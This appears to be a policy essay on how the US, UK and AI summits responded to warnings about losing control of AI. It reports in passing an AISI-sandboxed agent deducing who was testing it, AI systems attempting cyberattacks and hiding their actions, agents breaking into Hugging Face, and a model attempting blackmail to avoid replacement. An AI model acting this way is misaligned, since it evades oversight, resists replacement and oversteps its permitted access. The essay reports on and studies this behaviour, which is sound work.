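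While in office, Sullivan spoke about AI with urgency but said less about loss of control. A week before he left, a reporter asked him about the greatest threat to national security, and he named AI rather than China or Russia. "We have to stay ahead, and we have to shape the rules," he said, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he warned of a possible catastrophe, listing the spread of lethal weapons, mass disruption of jobs and widespread misinformation. He added that he was "not an AI doomer".

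Axios also reported that Biden's senior officials were blunter in private, where every conversation about AI came back to beating China. This fits what The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) calls "the Sullivan doctrine", under which the United States tried to stay several generations ahead in semiconductors and AI.

The administration's costliest decision on AI was to restrict China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, at the expense of Nvidia, one of America's most valuable companies. An official's support for the controls reveals little about whether they believed the warning, because people supported them for different reasons. The Harris brothers wanted chip controls partly to prevent loss of control. Ben Buchanan, who worked on the controls and later became the White House's special adviser on AI, described his own position on China as "maximalist"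 in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*. He said that officials had justified the controls by citing uses such as nuclear weapons and code-breaking, and that the policy made sense even for people who did not expect very powerful AI.

Buchanan argued that America's lead in computing power "buys us time" and that the country would get no credit for wasting that time. His main fear was that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would adopt AI too slowly, just as Britain and France had invented the tank but Germany used it better. Somebody worried about misalignment might instead want to spend the time learning to control AI. In *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, an interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times, Buchanan said that the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it left office.

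Sullivan thought the United States could compete with China and still cooperate with it. He set up talks with China on AI risk, and in November 2024 Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan compared this approach with the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow built weapons while negotiating limits on them.

Some people in the technology industry thought the administration took AI's dangers far too seriously. According to Axios, the investor Marc Andreessen called his discussions with Biden officials "absolutely horrifying" and feared they would strangle AI start-ups. Sullivan remembered a friendlier conversation, in which Andreessen told him that a national security adviser should also think about getting the world to run on American AI. Sullivan thought this was a fair point.

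### What was revoked and what survived

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the order's reporting requirement, including the duty to tell the government about tests for self-replication.

Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution in the summer of 2025 that the Trump administration had not discarded the memorandum, although the document still relied on definitions from the order Trump had revoked. The companies' promises had never depended on that order. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect, but the government had no way to enforce the promises.

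The idea that the government should test frontier models also survived the change of president. The AI Action Plan that Trump published in July 2025 included a section on evaluating these models for national security risks, which Bullock (2025) welcomed in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. According to the Congressional Research Service, some of the tasks in an order that Trump signed in 2026 resemble those in the one he had revoked.

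## Why did Britain take up the warning, and then set it aside?

On 29 March 2023, a week after the open letter asking for a pause, the British government published a policy white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed no new law or regulator. Existing regulators would apply five general principles, such as safety and fairness, to AI in their own fields. The white paper mentioned existential risk only briefly, as something unlikely that officials should keep under review. By early November, the same government had hosted a summit on frontier AI and announced a state institute to test such systems.

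### How Rishi Sunak took up the warning

In April 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, with £100 million in initial funding. Its original purpose was largely economic. Ministers wanted Britain to have its own expertise in these models and to adopt them safely.

On 24 May, Sunak met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis at 10 Downing Street. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to this meeting. Sunak recalled the three men telling him that AI was improving ever faster and would deeply affect jobs, national security and the work of government. The pace "was surprising even to them", he said. The official statement listed existential threats among the risks they had discussed. Eight days earlier, Altman had twice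 failed to explain his worst fear to a US Senate subcommittee.

In June Sunak chose someone who took the warning seriously to chair the taskforce. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, had written in the Financial Times two months earlier that the race to build "God-like AI" should slow down. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its advisers included Yoshua Bengio and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The taskforce hired researchers to look for dangerous abilities in new models. Its £100 million was a small sum for a government that spends more than £1 trillion a year, but it was several hundred times what the State Department paid for the Gladstone report.

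In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said that in "the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He quoted the statement on extinction, but added that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that AI companies should not be left to assess the safety of their own models, but he refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He chose to build the state's ability to test models first and leave legislation until later.

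The government published a discussion paper, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, to accompany the speech. The paper had separate sections on misuse, harm to society and loss of control, and covered both passive and active loss of control. Biden's executive order, signed a few days later, covered the same danger in a single clause.

At the Bletchley Park summit in November, where governments signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. It planned tests in four areas, including loss of control. But the institute was not a regulator, so it could not demand access to a model or block its release. Even so, Eastern Eye reported that critics argued it might slow innovation or duplicate the companies' own work.

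### The missing bill

In February 2024, Sunak's government accepted that the most capable models would eventually need binding rules, but it set no date. The Labour Party went further in its manifesto for that July's election, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, and two weeks later the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, said ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

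Peter Kyle, the new technology secretary, said in late 2024 that he would legislate the following year. He wanted to turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute independent of ministers. The plan was modest, since the companies had already agreed to the tests, but no bill appeared in 2025. By that summer, ministers wanted a broader law that would also cover copyright, which delayed legislation by at least another year.

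Meanwhile the government concentrated on growth. In January 2025 it published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. The plan's 50 recommendations were mainly about data centres, skills, and wider use of AI in business and public services. It recommended continued support for the institute and did not reject the warning. But Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, presented AI to the public mainly as a way to make the country richer and improve public services.

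By early 2026, ministers had a standard answer to questions about regulation. When an MP asked in February whether Britain's AI rules were adequate, Kanishka Narayan, a technology minister, replied that AI "is a general-purpose technology" and that Britain should regulate the "vast majority" of systems at the point of use. In April, when asked about independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities, he began his answer with the same sentence. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records both answers.

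IBM had recommended this approach to the Senate in 2023, and it has the same weakness in Britain. The words "vast majority" allowed an exception for frontier models, but the government had not proposed one.

Some of Labour's own MPs were unhappy. One was Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee and once worked for the communications regulator. In a December 2025 debate on AI safety, she said that Britain had refrained from regulating the internet in order to support innovation, and that big companies had largely taken it over (Parallel Parliament, 2025). American senators had made a similar complaint about social media two years earlier.

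### Did the institute change along with its name?

On 14 February 2025, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the announcement, the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, but all the security risks listed were forms of misuse, so somebody who read only the announcement could reasonably have concluded that Britain had stopped worrying about loss of control.

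The AI Security Institute's later research largely supports him. In April 2025 it published a set of tests for the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on keeping AI systems under control, backed by companies and other governments. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing, found that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These were controlled tests, and the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

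In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described new methods for finding out when and why models act against their users' intentions. It also reported placing an AI agent in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, identified one of its own human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This finding is directly relevant to the problem of models behaving differently when tested. Eastern Eye reported that in other tests, AI systems had attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hidden their actions without being instructed to do so.

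The institute's budget is harder to compare because the original £100 million was an initial sum for the taskforce, not an annual budget. The institute put its funding in 2025 at about £66 million a year. In September 2026 a government spokesperson called it the "best-funded, best-resourced security institute globally", as quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. None of this suggests that ministers underfunded it after changing its name.

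Ministers did change how they justified the institute. In a written answer in March 2026, Narayan told MPs that it worked with security experts to ensure that AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, he welcomed the institute's trends report as a way to "unlock" AI's benefits while keeping trust and safety "front and centre". The AI Security Institute itself still claims to be the largest government team in the world working on "AI safety and security research".

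The government postponed the law it had promised, and ministers said much less in public about loss of control. But there is little sign that the government retreated from research on the problem, which it continued to fund.

### Why did ministers retreat?

The change of government explains little. Sunak took up the warning but did not want a law soon, whereas Labour came to power having promised one. Some of the same people worked on both policies. Clifford helped prepare the Bletchley summit as Sunak's representative, then wrote Labour's growth plan. Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI in 2023, was a director of the institute by 2026. The election mainly removed a prime minister who had a personal interest in the subject.

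Labour's wish for economic growth explains the change in tone much better than it explains the missing bill. A government that wants hospitals and businesses to use more AI has an obvious reason not to dwell on the possibility that AI will escape human control. But Labour had promised to regulate only a handful of companies, most of them foreign, so the bill's direct cost to British businesses would probably have been small.

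Relations with Washington help to explain the delay, because most of those companies are American. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration on 11 February, and Kyle renamed the institute three days later. A government hoping for good trade terms from Trump had little reason to be the first to regulate American AI companies. American pressure may have prolonged the delay but did not start it, because the bill was already missing from Labour's programme in July 2024, when Biden was still president.

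The role of company lobbying is the hardest to judge. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In September 2026, Onwurah wrote to Narayan about Clifford, who was taking what she described as a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called this "a clear conflict of interest". But the appointment came more than a year after the retreat, so it is not evidence of why Britain retreated.

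AI companies may also have influence without lobbying. The institute relies on their goodwill to see new models early, which gives ministers a reason not to upset them.

### What changed in 2026?

Ministers began to sound more worried before Labour changed its leader. On 6 July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, called for global rules and warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). She seems to have been worried mainly about misuse. The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026) reported she would urge countries to cooperate before the technology fell into the wrong hands.

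Andy Burnham became prime minister later that month, around the time news broke that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. In her September letter, Onwurah asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough. Later reports said AI agents had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada, and an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying AI companies were failing to act responsibly. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence.

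On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Ed Miliband, Burnham's foreign secretary, said the company heads were warning governments not to rely on them to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he said, as quoted in ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He promised that Britain would make control of AI central to its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, and seek a single set of global safety standards.

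Sunak had called loss of control unlikely in the speech in which he raised it. Miliband did not call it unlikely, but he also did not say how likely he thought it was. His statement commits him to the view that companies cannot manage the danger alone, and a minister worried only about bioweapons could hold the same view.

Other ministers were less clear. At Labour's conference a few days later, Narayan, by then in the cabinet as AI minister, said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer consulted for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law. Copyright law lets owners sue a company that trains on their work without permission, but it does not ban frontier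 models, and it would not stop a company from building an uncontrollable system with licensed data.

The government's clearest statement came on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before a committee of senior MPs. The day before, de Zoete and his fellow director Nate Burnikell had written to warn him that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) considered the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors without human involvement. They wrote that this had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to extracts in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

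The directors said they were highly uncertain, but believed that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, also quotes them as saying there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

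Burnham told the committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. His office's account, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), sets out four principles that he wants the G20 to adopt in a "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
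- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first principle is about loss of control, and the second and third would make it easier to detect. Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's help to other countries.

It matters that the warning came from the government's own scientists. Ministers could suspect Altman or Amodei of exaggerating their products' power, but the institute has no AI model to sell. By paying for its research through the quiet years, ministers had kept a source of advice they were more likely to believe.

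Other events also pushed Burnham in this direction. The week before, a cyberattack had forced the work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and he said there was evidence that the attackers had used AI. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defence, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Much of that money could therefore go towards stopping ordinary hackers rather than preventing loss of control.

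### Did a law follow?

By early December 2026, the government had not introduced a bill on frontier AI. On 18 November, MPs from three parties on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed ten gaps in Britain's rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They said that ministers had no power to halt a model's release, companies had no duty to report incidents, and controls on training and on companies' internal use of models were insufficient. That last gap matters most for loss of control, and the companies' 2023 promises to the White House had it too.

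The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will act when the institute disagrees with it about safety. A member of the House of Lords had raised such a case in June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, saying that Anthropic had released its Fable 5 and Mythos models even though the institute had found ways around their safeguards before launch. The minister replied that the institute had tested both models before launch, which did not settle whether it should have been able to delay their release.

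The closest thing to a new law was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services such as energy and water. In July, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting the government shut down data centres if an AI system posed a catastrophic risk. Computer Weekly reported that Control AI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, supported him. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to help it understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from happening again. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, further regulations and an industry consultation would have to follow.

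Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that the government's amendment would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and punish those that refused. A developer could come under the law if, for example, an energy company used its model. These powers might help after an AI agent broke into a power station's computers, but they would probably not cover a model that deceived its developer in a laboratory. The bill had still not become law when Burnham spoke on 30 November.

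*Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reported that ministers now say openly that an international agreement should come first. On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release. Days earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had called for such testing to become the norm. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Reynolds feared Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed such a law, and that he said no country could pass one alone. Officials also worried that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator.

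Reynolds has a point about loss of control in particular. Parliament could set conditions for AI sold in Britain, as Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, argued in reply. But a system could escape during training in California, before it went on sale in Britain. British law could apply more directly to Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American parent company.

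His argument about access is weaker, because access was already uncertain without a law. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models, though the institute did test some of OpenAI's systems later that autumn. Smith, who opposes the government's amendment, cites research which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. If the EU's stricter AI laws explain the whole difference, they affect about one release in 25, which is a real drawback but much less serious than losing access to frontier models altogether.

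Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain also needs the support of both the United States and China for an international agreement. At the Security Council meeting where Miliband made his promise, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios opposed constraining AI with new global governance. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until the G20 leaders meet in November 2027.

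## What did governments agree at the AI summits?

British ministers want an international agreement on AI before a national law. Governments have issued a joint text at each of four AI summits, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. None of these texts is a treaty, so governments have no legal duty to follow them.

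| Summit | Who signed | Wording on AI escaping control | What governments promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | To study the risks together and write their own policies |
| Seoul, 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China | Models might "evade human oversight" | To help work out when a model's risks become severe |
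| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | None | To make AI inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain | None | To support voluntary projects that spread AI's benefits |

### How Bletchley brought in Washington and Beijing

The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) deals with loss of control in half a sentence. Its signatories agreed that substantial risks might arise from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control", and they saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. By signing, the United States, China and the European Union recognised misalignment as well as misuse as a source of risk, five months after company heads and researchers had published their one-sentence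 statement on extinction.

"Issues of control" is a vague phrase that could describe a chatbot that ignores its instructions or a system that nobody can switch off. The governments did not say how likely they thought the second was. They said they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, where a minister would probably think first of hackers and terrorists rather than AI escaping human control.

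The drafters won agreement partly by including something for every delegation. The declaration covers bias, privacy, disinformation and the gap between rich and poor countries as well as the dangers of frontier AI. This breadth suited the US government. On the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech in London about harms that AI was already causing, and asked whether an old man losing his health cover because of a faulty algorithm is not "existential for him".

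The governments also left each other free to regulate as they liked, accepting that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". No government had to change its approach to sign, so the EU could finish its AI Act, Biden could rely on the executive order he had signed two days earlier, and China could keep its rules for chatbots.

Britain kept the most sensitive subject, government testing of new models, out of the declaration. Rishi Sunak had invited China over the objections of some Conservatives, including the former prime minister Liz Truss. China joined the declaration, which mentioned the danger of losing control of AI, but did not take part in the second day's agreement on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants in that agreement, including OpenAI, Anthropic,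 Google DeepMind and Meta.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the Bletchley Declaration a "landmark agreement" that recognised a consensus. Governments agreed that the risks existed and deserved study, and they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on them. They did not settle which models would be too dangerous to build, who would decide, or how to respond if a company built one anyway.

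### What Seoul added

At the Seoul summit, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that refers to a "broad range of risks" but does not mention loss of control. Ministers from a larger group went further the next day. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples were deception, manipulation, getting round safeguards, and a model copying itself without a person's permission.

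This describes the danger far better than the Bletchley declaration did. Capability and propensity are two of the three conditions that scientists later set out for loss of control. The third is opportunity. The ministers also named misalignment and listed it separately from misuse.

The ministers were less sure how to deal with models that evade oversight. Their paragraph on chemical and biological weapons cited two treaties and a Security Council resolution, but they had no treaty to cite for these models, so they noted the importance of collecting more data and working with developers on safeguards. They also limited their duty to manage risks to "commercially or publicly available" models. That wording leaves out systems a company uses only in-house, as did the promises companies made to the White House in 2023.

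The most useful item was a plan to define thresholds, levels of risk that would be severe unless developers took precautions. Without a threshold, governments can agree that a model is risky and still disagree about whether to stop it. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made a stronger promise in Seoul than any government did. They said they would set risk thresholds and would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. As written, the promise could be expensive to keep, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. China's government signed none of the summit's three official documents.

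### Vance's speech in Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit jointly with India. People mostly remember it for the speech that JD Vance, the US vice president, gave on 11 February 2025. In Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025), he begins by saying he will talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, which had given the Bletchley summit its name. He argued that leaders usually respond to new technology with too much caution, and said he had never seen a breakthrough that so clearly called for the opposite.

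Vance made four main points: American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide, excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", American AI would stay free of ideological bias, and it would create jobs rather than destroy them. He compared AI with the steam engine and Bessemer steel, as people often do when they see it as a general-purpose technology. But he also wanted the most powerful systems built in the United States with American chips, and he promised to stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities.

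"The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," Vance said. He said countries would win it by building reliable power plants and chip factories, and he thought too many of America's friends were driving away both industry and electricity generation.

He said the loudest demands for regulation often came from companies that already had an advantage in the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He promised not to "snuff out" start-ups and graduate students.

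All the dangers in Vance's speech come from people: European regulators, big companies that want to censor their users, and authoritarian governments that steal technology. He closed with a story about the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, which he described as dangerous in the wrong hands and a tool of liberty in the right ones. The comparison leaves out misalignment, because a sword cannot act against the person holding it. He also said that concerns about safety should not all be thrown out. He never argued that loss of control was impossible or unlikely, but moved on to subjects he thought more important.

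### Was he right about the incumbents?

Business groups and free-market writers welcomed the speech. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called it "a much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits that had treated AI mainly as a safety issue. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a rejection of Europe's precautionary approach, under which developers may have to show that a product is safe before selling it. The think tank prefers "permissionless innovation", which lets people try things first and leaves lawmakers to deal with harms as they appear. The argument for this is that precaution causes harm nobody sees, such as when a medicine arrives five years late.

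Vance's suspicion also had some basis. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Sam Altman had asked for a licensing agency, and a company with hundreds of lawyers can get a licence more easily. Josh Hawley had raised much the same worry at that hearing.

But a company can have a selfish reason to warn about a real danger. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had given the Senate stronger warnings than Altman had, and neither ran a company with a leading model to protect. Governments can also write rules that spare small firms. Biden's reporting requirement, for example, mainly covered models that cost far more to train than any graduate student could afford.

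Bengio responded on social media that the summit had missed an opportunity. He welcomed its discussions of health and the environment, but said AI would bring the promised benefits only if leaders faced the risks of frontier models. He said those risks could arrive soon enough to require much more serious attention.

Dario Amodei also called the summit a missed opportunity. He agreed with Vance that democracies should stay ahead in AI, but he wanted governments to discuss misuse, autonomous AI and lost jobs with more urgency. He expected AI systems to amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. By Vance's test, Amodei's advice is suspect because he is an incumbent, but the test does not apply to Bengio, who is not one.

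Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that AI had to be safe and have people's confidence, though she too promised to cut red tape. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift, with the United States wanting few rules, Europe wanting more, and China expanding its industry with state support.

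Much of the disagreement between Vance and his critics is about how much time governments have to respond. If AI spreads as slowly as steel did, they can watch for accidents and pass laws over decades. If Amodei's dates were even roughly right, they would have had only a few years. Vance did not discuss that possibility, or the possibility that harm from a system that has escaped control might be impossible to undo.

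### Why did the United States and Britain refuse to sign?

The Paris statement contained little about safety for Vance to object to. Its signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, then discussed digital divides, market concentration, jobs and AI's energy use. The statement omitted the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul. It also did not mention systems that evade oversight, although the first International AI Safety Report had covered the subject two weeks earlier.

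The Trump administration did not publish a detailed explanation for refusing to sign, so its reasons have to be inferred from Vance's speech, which Deseret News (2025) treated as a guide to the administration's approach to AI, including its wish to limit regulation. Vance wanted international rules that encourage AI rather than strangle it, and he disliked what he saw as social agendas in technology. It was therefore easy for him to reject a text that promoted inclusive and sustainable AI and called for more coordination on governance. His refusal is poor evidence of how he viewed the warning that AI could escape human control, because the text did not include that warning.

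Britain's stated reason suggests that it thought the text too weak, whereas Vance's speech suggests that Washington thought such texts too restrictive. A British government spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Keir Starmer's office denied following the Americans and said it did not know their reasons.

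Not everyone believed this. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was unclear what the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it would help Britain work closely with the United States. Three days after the refusal, Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute, which fits the stated concern with national security but would also have pleased the US government.

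Britain's explanation for not signing the Paris declaration became harder to accept a year later, when it signed the New Delhi declaration, which was no firmer on governance or national security. The United States signed the New Delhi declaration too.

### New Delhi

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and wanted poorer countries to get a larger share of AI's benefits. The declaration covers access to computing power, skills, science, economic growth, and "secure and trusted" AI. Its projects are voluntary, and on security it relies largely on technical measures and voluntary industry measures. Russell told the news agency AFP that such promises were not worthless, but that countries should build on them with binding ones.

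More governments signed the declaration in New Delhi than at any earlier summit, and the United States and China both signed for the first time since Bletchley. Getting their agreement meant adopting a text that committed them to almost nothing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and he could support the declaration without contradicting that position.

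### The Paris Call of November 2026

The summer's incidents with AI agents changed what some governments were willing to state in writing. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, and the Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The call followed a September appeal by national leaders for control of frontier models.

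The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories. Six are countries: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Ten are companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Four civil society groups also signed, including Bengio's organisation LawZero.

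By the next day, the list of signatories in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had grown to include Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and no longer included Sakana AI. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) had reported that Andy Burnham wanted to be "clear eyed" about AI's risks, but had not mentioned signing the declaration.

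The signatories included "loss of control" in the text, which governments had not done at any of the four summits. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, particularly for misuse and "growing autonomy or model misalignment". They also agreed that sharing timely information about "AI control incidents" is valuable, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

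Developers promised mechanisms to shut models down, "including during training and internal use". The promise covers the period before release, which both the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul ministers had neglected. However, it extends only to operations within the developers' control. If a model copied itself to somebody else's computers, switching off the company's own servers would not be enough to stop it.

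Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, so the thresholds planned in Seoul were still missing two and a half years later. It also has no deadlines or penalties. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. They committed to strict compliance with national safety standards, but this has little effect in countries that have not set any.

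US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. The companies that did sign have not agreed on what a model would have to do before they must shut it down.

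## How has Congress responded since 2025?

Sam Altman had been the best-known supporter of AI licensing, and in May 2023 he asked senators for a licensing agency and safety tests. When he returned on 8 May 2025 for a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about staying ahead of China, Republicans controlled both chambers. Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's Republican chairman, asked how harmful it would be to make companies get government approval in advance, and Altman said it would be disastrous.

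But over the next year and a half, members of both parties began to raise loss of control without a witness explaining it first.

### The China committee hearing of June 2025

On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. The official transcript, *ALGORITHMS AND AUTHORITARIANS* (2025), shows how strongly the framing of AI as a weapon shaped the discussion. John Moolenaar of Michigan, the Republican chairman, said the country was in a new Cold War. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", because the first country to reach superintelligence would probably set the rules for everyone else.

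Four of the sixteen members present also raised the possibility of losing control of AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight a rogue AI army. He said that both American and Chinese AI "should not be released until we know it is safe", and that he was working on a bill to require artificial general intelligence to be aligned with human values. But he went straight from the film to the danger of China dominating the technology, which is a different problem, because an AI system that spies on Americans for Beijing is still under human control.

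Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude, working for a fictional company, sometimes tried to blackmail the executive who planned to replace it. He asked whether he should worry about his own computer turning on him. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said no, because American companies study this behaviour and publish what they find. He added that nobody would know if Chinese models behaved the same way. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied.

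Mark Beall, who had co-written the Gladstone report for the State Department, told the committee that there were two races. One was with China, for commercial and military advantage. He described the other, towards superintelligence, as "humanity against time". He asked Congress for a classified programme to test whether models could escape human control or be used as weapons. He also wanted narrow talks with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

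Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that AI would soon do its own research and solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control". He asked for a red line that China must not cross. Beall said the line should be the point where a system could build its own successors, which he said would be dangerous in any country. Moran agreed and repeated that America had to win the race.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest to the researchers' warning. She asked whether a loss of control by any country, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. She had run out of time, so she asked for the answer in writing.

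Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, objected most directly. He thought that "safety and speed are conflicting values". Clark answered that seat belts and airbags had helped sell cars. Johnson said he wanted to believe this. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, sided with Johnson and suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about risk. Clark's comparison works best for faults that customers can see. Customers cannot easily tell whether a model deceived its developer during training, so companies have less commercial reason to prevent such deception.

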